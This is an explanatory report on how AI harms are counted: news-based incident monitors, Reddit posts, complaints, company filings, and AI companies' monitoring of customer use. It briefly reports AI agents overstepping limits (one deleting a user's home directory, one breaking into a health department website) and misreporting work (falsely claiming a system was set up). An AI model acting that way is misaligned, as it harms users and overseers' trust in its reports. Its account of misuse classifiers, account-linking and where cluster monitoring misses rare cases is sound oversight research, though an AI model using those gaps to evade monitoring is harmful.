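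Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and details such as the country and type of harm. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. It does this once, when the entry goes online, so a correction printed later doesn't change the entry. The label and the summary can also contradict each other. The monitor counts an entry of 9 November 2026 about AI-assisted hacking in Hyderabad as a hazard because, according to the explanation for its label, no harm has occurred. But according to the summary, the case involved "significant financial fraud".

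Country labels can be wrong in the same way as place names in conflict databases. *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* ("The Occurrence of Incidents in the Use of Artificial Intelligence"), by the monitor's developers Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, describes a search for Slovenia in the version in use in 2024. The search returned two entries, one of them about Microsoft's carbon emissions. An article had pointed out that the company used more electricity than Slovenia.

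### Lifeguards and forest fires

The OECD's monitor sometimes labels systems meant to prevent harm as hazards. Of 16 entries dated 28 and 29 June 2026, eight were labelled hazards, and three of those were for such systems: cameras that warn lifeguards about drowning swimmers in Germany, a disaster-mapping platform in South Korea, and an app by Mexican students that identifies areas at risk of forest fires. The monitor's automatic explanation for the app was that its use "could plausibly lead to preventing an AI Incident", which is the opposite of a hazard.

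By October, the explanations had begun to include a category called "Beneficial Use", which is missing from the OECD's description of its method. The OECD probably added it to keep out entries like these. If so, the number of recorded hazards could have fallen in the second half of 2026 only because the classifier changed.

On 10 November 2026, the list still included other doubtful hazards, such as Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese optical parts for data centres and a German official's forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. The incidents listed that day were debatable too. They included Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs, which was classed as a violation of labour rights although redundancies are often legal.

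The OECD's method notes give accuracy figures only for the program it replaced in November 2024. OECD's *Event Registry data* reports a precision of 89% and a recall of 90% in detecting incidents, but only 57% for identifying the type of harm. The detection test used 245 examples of incidents and 94 of other events. The program must have wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94, a false-positive rate of 29%.

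Real cases made up 72% of that test, but only about 1% of the AI-related events that the current monitor analyses become entries. At a base rate of 1%, the old program's error rates would give a precision of 3%. That is surely too low, because the developers picked the 94 examples for their resemblance to incidents, and most AI news is easier to rule out. The test's 89% precision is much too high an estimate for a live monitor, because real cases are far rarer in the news than in the test. A live monitor's precision could be almost anywhere between these two figures.

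### One event, several entries

To find duplicates, the OECD's program converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the new summary $a$ and each existing one $b$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning. The program picks the ten closest entries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. For a subject with many entries, such as deepfake scams, the ten closest could all be other scams, which would leave out the right match.

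This step can split one event into two entries or merge two events into one. In October 2026, AI systems found serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. The OECD's monitor has two entries on this, a day apart, one labelled a hazard in the United Kingdom and the other an incident in the United States. Another October entry describes a former investigator in Georgia who used Flock's licence-plate readers to stalk his ex-wife, but the explanation for its label discusses a tool that maps surveillance cameras. The program seems to have merged two stories about the same company.

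The monitor can also duplicate events that are covered again later. It collects articles about an event for four days, much longer than GDELT's 15 minutes, but the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. AI harms often return to the news after months, when someone sues or a court rules. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department's website. An entry dated 10 November counts this breach as an incident because the prime minister had just announced an AI regulator in response. The similarity check could link such a story to an entry from June, but a summary about a new regulator may look more like other stories about regulation.

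*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* shows how much raw counts from a news monitor can overstate the number of incidents. The researchers searched the OECD's monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries. After removing duplicates and general articles about the problem, they were left with three cases, involving four people. For 2024, they went from eight entries to one case. The raw count therefore rose almost tenfold between the two years, while the number of cases rose from one to three, an increase that could easily be chance.

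### Ten entries a day or thirty

The OECD says in one part of its method description that the monitor identifies "around 10" incidents or hazards a day from about 1,000 AI events, and in another part that it detects 30 a day on average. The OECD does not explain the difference.

The monitor's running total implies a third rate of about 21 a day, having risen from about 16,133 on 29 June 2026 to 18,935 on 10 November. The lower figure could be out of date, and the higher one could be a count from before the program merges duplicates or from an unusually busy period. Some of the growth in the total might also come from older events, because the OECD has been running its current method on news from before November 2024.

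That work has changed the historical record. The monitor had 12,883 entries at the end of August 2024. Even at 10 new entries a day, the current system would have added more than 5,000 by spring 2026, but the total by then was only 14,530. The OECD must have removed or merged more than 3,000 older entries. Removing bad entries is sensible, but it means that any count quoted from the monitor needs a search date.

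### Volunteers and editors

The AIID defines an incident more broadly than the OECD does. Its definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so near misses and unproven accusations can both count. Editors read each submission, decide whether it describes a distinct incident, and attach later articles to the same entry, even years afterwards.

This produces a much smaller and cleaner database. It had 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, and its entry numbers had reached 1697 by September. The search for chatbot cases involving self-harm matched only 12 of its entries from 2025, but six of them were individual cases. The OECD's 77 entries contained three individual cases. The comparison is rough, because the researchers searched the OECD's monitor through its preset filters and may have missed mislabeled cases.

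Even with cleaner entries, counting them doesn't measure the number of victims, because one AIID entry can describe a single death or hundreds of similar cases. In January 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cited an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. An incident database could reasonably record all of those images as a single entry.

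The AIID also depends on a small group of contributors. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people, an average of 40 each. Most of them submit incidents they happen to read about, though some run keyword searches or use language models and Google Translate to follow foreign news. If a few of the busiest contributors stopped or took up a new subject, the trend in reported incidents could change.

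New entries often concern old events. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database added the 2022 arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant for using Flock's cameras to track his wife. It also added a knife attack on three children in Zürich in October 2024, after the indictment revealed that the attacker used ChatGPT to plan it. Counts for recent years are therefore provisional, and charts will tend to understate the latest year. The Kansas case entered the database a few days before a similar one from California, so someone may have been looking specifically for misuse of Flock's cameras.

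### A second model on top

The AIID's entries are also hard to sort, and MIT's tracker addresses this problem. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model rates the severity of each incident on 13 types of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Readers can then count, for example, how many recorded incidents involved serious financial loss. The tracker does not find incidents that nobody submitted.

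The published accuracy check for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) covered only ten incidents. Two reviewers classified each incident independently, then agreed on a joint answer. The researchers compared eight language models with the joint answers. They measured agreement on severity with a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The reviewers' independent classifications scored only 0.31 against each other. Several models scored at least that high against the joint answers.

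This is a low bar, and the comparison favours the models. Errors by either reviewer lower their agreement score, but a model is compared with an answer that the reviewers have discussed and corrected. A model as good as one reviewer should therefore score higher than the reviewers do.

The models did worst on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the joint answers less often than chance would predict. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human score on all five classification schemes. But they tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them, and MIT plans a larger study with separate cases. The pilot also covered only ten of the 13 types of harm that the tracker now rates. The missing three are presumably the later additions, which include psychological harm, the type most relevant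 to chatbots.

### More harm or more news

The OECD writes on its monitor's front page that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention, but that their share of all AI news has fallen. Neither trend is enough to show whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous.

The number of recorded incidents depends on at least four things: how often AI causes harm per use, how much people use it, how likely the press is to report the harm, and how often the monitor makes errors. If the monitor keeps about 10 of 1,000 events a day, a one-percentage-point rise in its false-positive rate would roughly double the count. The method also changed in November 2024, so comparisons with earlier years are fair only if the OECD has reprocessed the news from those years.

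Measuring stories about AI harm as a share of all AI news adjusts for growth in coverage, as FiveThirtyEight tried to do with the Nigerian kidnappings. It doesn't adjust for growth in the use of AI. Stories about funding rounds and product launches also lower the share even when AI is no safer, so a falling share means only that news of AI harm grew more slowly than other AI news.

ChatGPT alone grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. *A pragmatic classification framework* used such figures, together with OpenAI's data on how its models respond, to estimate how often chatbots respond badly when US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. By its estimate, users had about 4 million such conversations in 2024, and the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million. In 2025, it responded badly in about 4 million of 12 million. The number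 of bad responses rose by two thirds, but the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

These numbers are shaky because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. The researchers' own simulation gave only a 59% probability that both use had grown and harm per conversation had fallen. Still, a news-based count could not have produced this result.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and groups the themes by whether their share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. The number of reports on a theme can rise even when its share declines. If a theme's share fell from 20% to 10% while total reports tripled, the number of reports on that theme would rise by half.

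The AIID's count is also rising, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index quoted by the security company RockCyber. The OECD's monitor adds about 21 entries a day, so it grows by more in three weeks than the AIID did in all of 2025. Hazards, duplicates and general articles explain part of this gap, and the AIID's dependence on volunteers probably explains some of the rest.

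The AIID's editor Daniel Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes an opposite bias, in which each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine. It argues that this second effect is probably much stronger, but doesn't measure either one. Declines are therefore hard to interpret. Booth reports that MIT's tool showed a fall in incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination in 2025. Fewer may have occurred, or journalists may have stopped finding them new.

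### Countries and languages

African countries account for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026, according to the database's *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population but less internet access, so its expected share of AI incidents is below a fifth, by an unknown amount.

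According to the database, the gap is structural, because harms that never become public can't enter a public record. But missing reports can't be the only cause. If they were, the two databases should have similar shares of African entries, and the AIID's share is three times as high. The AIID scans African news sources and fact-checking services, which probably contributes to its higher share. The OECD's monitor is about ten times larger, so it probably still has more African entries in total, including duplicates.

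Other databases are also lopsided. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 60% of the incidents in AIAAIC, another hand-edited collection, came from three countries. In the AIID, most incidents involved systems from American companies, and the most frequent sources were American or European newspapers. This is partly expected because American companies make the most widely used chatbots. But *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' disclosures, warns that relying on the media overrepresents large, English-speaking AI companies.

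It is unclear which languages the OECD's monitor covers. At its launch, the OECD described a platform that collected more than a million stories a day from 150,000 sources. The note on the old method mentions 150,000 English articles a day, while the current description gives the same figure without naming a language. All three descriptions could be true if about one story in seven is in English and the monitor used only those. Recent entries include a WhatsApp scam in the Turkish province of Kocaeli and a Bulgarian ombudsman's objection to automated disability reviews. These look like local-language stories, but both countries also have news sites in English.

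Nobody appears to have measured recall by language for any of these monitors. A low count for Vietnamese could mean that Event Registry covers few Vietnamese newspapers, that the tags work badly in Vietnamese, that GPT-4o mini discards more of the summaries, or that there were few incidents. *RiskNet* (2026), a multilingual dataset of AI incidents from the news, recommends publishing the mix of sources alongside any comparison between languages. This would at least show whether the monitor had few Vietnamese sources.

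### Which harms and whose

News outlets favour sudden harms with an identifiable victim, and gradual harms may never become a single event that a database can record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD's monitor, the AIID and AIAAIC. Each had entered the record through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none contained a child's own account.

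The maker of the AI system is often missing too. According to Booth, more than a third of the AIID's incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. When a deepfake scam circulates on Facebook, the report names Meta, but usually not the tool that made the video. Ranking AI companies by recorded incidents therefore penalises those whose products are easy to recognise.

*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of how the databases treat one group, workers. In August 2024, Ledford searched the OECD's monitor for US incidents since January 2023 that affected workers, and found 600. The AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents, searched the articles for words such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", and read the results. The search found 126 incidents, of which 57 concerned harm to workers.

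The totals differ more than tenfold, even though the OECD search covered only 19 months and one country. Much of the difference comes from the rules for what to include. Ledford excluded harms that hadn't happened yet, whereas 35% of the OECD's worker entries were future threats. That share was 70% in arts and entertainment, and 25% across all the OECD's entries. Removing the future threats would still leave about 390 entries. Some of those are probably duplicates, and some may be mislabeled, because the search used the old program, which identified the affected group correctly only about two thirds of the time.

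The AIID figure, by contrast, can miss relevant incidents. A report on a warehouse injury that used none of Ledford's search words would not be among the 57. Some search words were also much more precise than others. All six incidents found with "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 found with "compensation" were.

Some of the OECD's entries on work are still forecasts. Of the 12 entries dated 22 October 2026, three were about jobs. One covered Barclays' plan to cut about 5,000 jobs. The other two covered a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers and a warning about inequality from officials at the IMF and the OECD itself.

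## User posts, complaints and company filings as sources on AI harm

News-based monitors can find only harms that journalists have reported, and many are too minor or private to make the news. In June 2026, a faulty smart lock shut a Chinese family with a six-month-old baby out of their home. The after-sales hotline offered only an AI agent, and after about 50 minutes the mother paid a locksmith. China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) mentions the case in its coverage of a consumer association's report. Without a complaint, the case would probably not have become public.

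Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) point out in *The AI incident disclosure shadow* that databases built from media reports do not systematically capture internal failures or those that a company resolves without reporting them publicly.

Some of these harms also appear in posts, complaints to regulators, company filings and chat logs. Meador (2025), a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote about a 16-year-old who took his own life and left no note, only a long series of conversations with ChatGPT. Outsiders rarely see such logs, but they can read posts, some complaints and the filings of listed companies.

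### From Reddit posts to a list of harms

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Jacqueline Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, searched Reddit's user-run forums for posts about AI harm. They first labelled 124 posts by hand and used them to write instructions for a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to identify such posts. They ran the model on a sample from all active forums in May and June 2026 and kept the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm. After refining the instructions on another 310 labelled posts, they ran the model on about 5.75 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026. It flagged 574,761, or 10%.

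To build the list of harms, the model reduced each flagged post to a few short concepts, such as "API token leaks", and merged similar concepts in batches until 43,000 remained. The researchers gave it the 20,000 most common concepts in a single prompt, and it arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subtypes. It then assigned the posts to these categories, often placing one post in several. The whole analysis cost about $3,500 in computing, so a small consumer group could afford to repeat it.

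Keeping only the most common concepts is an odd choice for a system meant to find emerging harms, because very few people may have posted about a new harm. If the man who replaced his table salt with bromide had written about it on Reddit, this step could easily have removed his case. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that some themes appeared in the posts but were too rare to get their own subtype.

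### What the expert lists lacked

Rowe and colleagues compared their list with MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks from the expert literature into 24 kinds. The list fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and missed three: concentration of power, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. Reddit users mostly write about their own lives, and more than 70% of the flagged posts described harm to the person posting.

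The researchers also name four harms that MIT's list lacks:

- pay and scheduling algorithms that treat gig workers unfairly;
- products that use customers' data to train AI without proper consent;
- extra work for employees whose managers adopt AI too early;
- grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion.

The first three are mostly finer divisions of known risks. For example, the paper's own comparison places the gig-work subtype under MIT's "unequal performance across groups". The extra detail is still useful because a regulator can do more about privacy settings that reset after every update than about "privacy" in general. Grief over a lost companion is the clearest addition, with 8,477 posts and no counterpart in MIT's list.

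The posts also show how familiar risks are changing. Complaints about AI agents rose steeply in early 2026. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another user's agent reported that a system was fully set up when its backend did not exist. In such cases, users may not learn of the harm until much later, if at all.

### Earlier detection is argued, not shown

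According to the paper's conclusion, the method cuts the time needed to detect harms from months to days. The best evidence for this is two spikes in posts about companion grief, one in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and one in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Rowe and colleagues write that the effects of such changes appeared in their data within days.

But they ran the model in August 2026, and it built the grief category from all 18 months of posts, including both spikes. A live system in August 2025 would have had to recognise the new harm from the posts available at the time. The paper also doesn't compare its dates with those in any incident database. Earlier detection is plausible, because users can post the same day while a reporter needs time to investigate. But the GPT-4o backlash is a weak example, because it was loud enough for OpenAI to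 bring the model back for a while.

For a fair test, researchers would rerun the analysis for each month, using only the posts written by then. They could then compare the date when each harm first got its own category with the date of the first matching entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID). They would also need to count the new categories that turned out not to reflect real harms.

The method may also exaggerate growth. The number of flagged posts rose over the 18 months, but the researchers had selected forums by their share of harm posts in the last two months. That selection would include forums that filled with complaints in 2026 but could leave out forums that had many in early 2025 and few since. The selected forums could therefore show an increase even if Reddit as a whole did not.

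### Why recall is probably below 97%

To check the filter, two researchers read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged posts. The paper reports a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.84. These figures imply that 35 of the flagged posts and one of the unflagged posts were about AI harm, so recall in the sample was 35 out of 36.

That estimate is unreliable because unflagged posts are about nine times as numerous as flagged ones, so the single missed post represents far more posts than any of the 35 correct ones does. It would be a good estimate if the filter had flagged half of all posts.

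| | Posts checked | Really about AI harm | Posts in the full dataset | Implied number about AI harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 35 (70%) | 574,761 | about 402,000 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 1 (2%) | 5,179,744 | about 104,000 |

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{402{,}000}{402{,}000 + 104{,}000} \approx 80\%$$

This correction is a new calculation from the paper's published figures and does not appear in the paper. It is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed post. One of the 50 unflagged posts checked was about AI harm, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 10.6% for the share of such posts among all unflagged posts. Recall could therefore be between 42% and 99%, even if the precision of 70% is exactly right. If 500 unflagged posts were read and ten were about AI harm, the range for recall would narrow to roughly 68% to 89%.

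Precision stays the same after reweighting. Accuracy even rises, from 84% to about 95%, because most posts are unflagged and the filter is nearly always right about those.

At 70% precision, about 172,000 of the flagged posts are not about AI harm. Rowe and colleagues deliberately let the filter flag too many posts and relied on the later sorting step to remove the irrelevant ones. But the "Other" category holds only 21,629 posts, so many of the irrelevant posts probably remain in the harm categories.

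### Fears, annoyances and missing people

Even a correctly flagged post may not describe an AI incident as the OECD defines it. The largest category, user frustration, makes up 45% of flagged posts, many of them routine complaints about slow software or usage limits. Only 5,393 posts, just under 1%, are in the category for severe mental health crises and self-harm.

A post may also describe a fear instead of an event. The filter accepted posts about hypothetical harms if the writer was clearly distressed, and about 41,000 posts concern anxiety about AI itself. The subtype for leaks of personal data has 36,045 posts, but the writers often only fear a leak. One had used a chatbot as a therapist, deleted the account and was now "terrified" that the chats would get out. Counting that post as a data breach would be wrong, though the writer's distress is real.

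Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues warn that their list probably underrepresents harms to older people, women, non-English speakers and marginalised groups. They did not test the model systematically in languages other than English. The parent in the tuberculosis case, or a Hausa speaker given bad malaria advice, is unlikely to appear in this dataset. People who don't know that AI was involved are also unlikely to appear, because the filter excludes posts that don't explicitly mention an AI tool.

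Posts are also hard to verify. Reddit accounts are mostly anonymous, and the researchers plan to release only summaries to protect users' privacy. Readers would have little evidence to check whether an agent really deleted those files, and coordinated false posts could look the same as genuine ones.

### Complaints to regulators and consumer groups

Filing a formal complaint usually takes more effort than writing a post, and the published counts are small. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* used a public records request to find that an FTC database held about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, in September 2025. The low count is weak evidence that harm is rare, since most people with a problem may never think to write to the FTC.

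The complaints vary widely in seriousness. In FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), which contains the released texts, one user accuses OpenAI of keeping data it claimed to have deleted, and another objects that shared links exposed private conversations. Gizmodo's *This was trauma by simulation* quotes a complaint from a mother who feared ChatGPT was making her son's delusions worse and had been unable to find a contact number for the company. Like Reddit posts, these accounts are unverified, but an agency can contact the complainant and investigate.

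The China Consumers Association handles far more complaints, 985,928 in the first half of 2026. It reported a notable increase in complaints about AI customer service and general-purpose AI tools, but China Daily gives no separate count for them. The association mainly sorts complaints by product and type of dispute, so it could have filed the family's case under household electronics or after-sales service. Counting AI cases would require searching the text of the complaints, which has the same problems of precision and recall as searching Reddit.

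Complaint counts can also rise because AI makes complaining easier. Brennan (2026) reports in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* that Ireland's data protection regulator is receiving many more complaints as people use AI to write them. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* describes a similar problem at public bodies in the UK. These complaints need not be about AI, but counts of complaints about AI could be inflated in the same way.

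There is still no obvious single place to report an AI harm. The United States has federal channels for reporting aviation incidents and medical-device failures, but Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) found no central equivalent for AI. The AIID accepts public submissions, and the OECD has said it is developing an open submission process for its own monitor. The OECD also plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. These additions could bring in cases that never made the news, though a court ruling may come years after the harm.

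Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that AI incident reporting will be unreliable without standards, which do not yet exist. One consequence is inflated counts. If the mother had also posted on Reddit and spoken to a newspaper, a monitor combining all three sources could count her son's case three times. Matias and Zhang also recommend making reports easier to file. That should bring in more real cases, but the Irish experience suggests that the regulator would need more staff to read them.

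### What companies tell investors

Listed companies in the United States must publish regular reports for investors, and Chincholikar and Chawla checked how often these mention known AI incidents. They matched 307 of 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 to 21 US-listed companies that had developed or used the systems involved. Most of the other incidents involved private companies, organisations they could not identify with confidence, or no named organisation. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307.

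They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and special-event reports for the 12 months after the incident.

| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

In 194 of the 278 cases, the general language was only loosely relevant, matching either the technology or the type of harm but not both.

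The search could have missed some disclosures. The researchers read the full filings for 40 of the 300 incidents with no specific mention and found no missed disclosures. A sample of that size still allows a miss rate of up to about 7%, or about 21 missed disclosures across the 300 incidents, three times the seven they found. Even then, more than 90% of the incidents would have no specific mention.

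The disclosed cases mostly involved large losses or legal trouble. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI led to a specific disclosure. Only two of the 42 incidents rated severe did, though the numbers are too small to show whether severity affects disclosure.

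None of this shows that the companies broke the law. They must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an injury that costs Alphabet almost nothing may not qualify. Chincholikar and Chawla also note that a company may have discussed an incident elsewhere, such as in a press release or an earnings call.

It would be more useful for a monitor to know how many AI harms appear in filings but not in the news. This study can't measure that, because every incident in the sample came from a database built on media reports. To find out, someone would have to start with the filings, pick out the AI failures in them and look for each one in the AIID.

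## How AI companies monitor their customers' use

An AI company can usually read its customers' conversations with its model, so it can learn what the model told them without a complaint or a filing. Companies monitor these conversations in layers. Classifiers screen each exchange, other programs look for patterns across an account or a group of accounts, and a grouping system looks for unanticipated kinds of use. Human investigators follow up the most serious leads, and the company can then ban the accounts or share its findings with governments.

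Companies use several layers of safeguards because each layer often fails. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain that a harmful request that gets past one safeguard may still be caught by the next. They also warn that methods for monitoring AI systems have "substantial limitations".

### Screening each exchange

A classifier reads a message, or a message and the model's reply, and returns a verdict or a score. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, for example, are language models trained to read a written policy and answer "safe" or "unsafe" (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). The operator sets a threshold, and the system blocks or escalates anything that scores above it.

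The main weakness of this layer is that a single exchange often doesn't show what the user intends. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the threat activity the company sees in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. A fraudster and an honest shopkeeper can send the same request for a website, so no threshold applied to that request can separate them.

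### Adding up an account

Looking at a whole account gives the company more evidence than looking at a single message. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless messages. A harmless user who sends 1,000 messages should get about one flag, and if the errors were independent, the chance of getting ten or more would be about 1 in 9 million. The errors aren't independent, because the same harmless activity can cause them repeatedly. A crime novelist, for example, can set off the same classifier every day for a year. Ten flags are still a much better reason to review an account than one.

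Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described some of the signals it combines. Most of the detail concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic bans competitors from doing it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 670 per account.

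The page's example of a typical prompt is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Nothing is wrong with one such request, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Some accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests.

Anthropic described larger campaigns in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. The last column of the table is calculated from the report's figures.

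| Company accused | Period | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | about 13 |
| Alibaba | busiest day | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | about 860 |

An ordinary user might send six requests a day, and in Moonshot's case ordinary users had written the requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Scoring each account separately would probably have revealed very little, so the links between accounts matter more than the content of any one of them.

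Banning accounts one at a time doesn't work well either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Anthropic, which made these attributions, competes with the companies it accuses and lobbies for export controls against their country. It says it based the attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but outsiders can't check most of this evidence.

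In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. If that estimate covers only the campaigns Anthropic can detect, it can't distinguish copiers who have stopped from those who have learned to avoid detection.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

Classifiers and account scores find what someone has told them to look for. Anthropic built Clio to find the rest. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that sorts large numbers of conversations by topic without anyone reading them. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights, and several other AI companies have similar tools. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, who tested its privacy protections, set out the steps:

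1. A small language model reads each conversation and writes a short note on, for example, what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out anything that identifies a person.
2. Another model turns each note into an embedding, as the OECD's monitor does with news summaries.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, or clusters.
4. The system deletes every cluster with too few conversations or too few users. The minimum might be 50 conversations.
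5. A larger model reads a random sample of notes from each remaining cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
6. A final model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more is acceptable.

In the third step, k-means tries to make the notes in each cluster as similar as possible. If $e_i$ is the embedding of note $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the average of the cluster it belongs to, the algorithm looks for the grouping that minimises

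$$\sum_{i} \lVert e_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from "Writing assistance" and work down to "Assistance writing a dark comedy".

Deleting small clusters protects people whose conversations are unusual. If only one user had asked about replacing table salt with sodium bromide, a cluster for that conversation would describe the user's medical history, and a relative might recognise it. A summary of at least 50 conversations should describe only what many people have in common.

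The same rule can hide a rare harm. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 involves bromide, and the company analyses a million conversations. It should find about ten, which is too few for a cluster of their own. It would have to analyse five million conversations to expect 50.

Even this is optimistic, because k-means puts every conversation in some cluster, and the ten bromide conversations would probably end up in a large one about low-salt diets. If that cluster held 5,000 conversations and the larger model read 50 of the notes, there would be only about a 10% chance that any of them mentioned bromide, and the model would still have to include it in a two-sentence summary. Lowering the minimum cluster size wouldn't help. The company would need many more clusters, or a separate search for conversations far from the centre of their cluster.

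### Five conversations about elections

A company can also use the tool to measure topics it has chosen in advance. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%.

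Even if that last figure, 0.002%, was calculated from all 250,000 conversations, it represents only five of them. Chance alone could produce five cases with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 21,000. Errors by the program that labelled the conversations could matter more. Even with an extremely good false-positive rate of 1 in 50,000, it would flag about five conversations as violations in a week when nobody had broken any rules.

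The figure is still useful as evidence that blatant violations are a tiny share of use, but at the same rate, a billion conversations would contain 20,000 of them. The figure also leaves out ambiguous requests, such as a harmless-looking translation that ends up in a propaganda campaign.

Outsiders have had some access to the tool. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the results independently. This lets outside researchers ask questions the company might not have thought of or wanted to ask. But the groups received aggregate data, so they could easily miss the same rare harms.

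### What human investigators find

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators get leads from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. The investigators work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user is. They then ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers and sometimes share them with governments.

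Investigations often uncover something quite different from what prompted them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed expert community in Israel, with a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. A classifier that assessed each post separately could not have found this link.

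In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported on two more campaigns, which Antoniuk (2026) summarises in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and wrote much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

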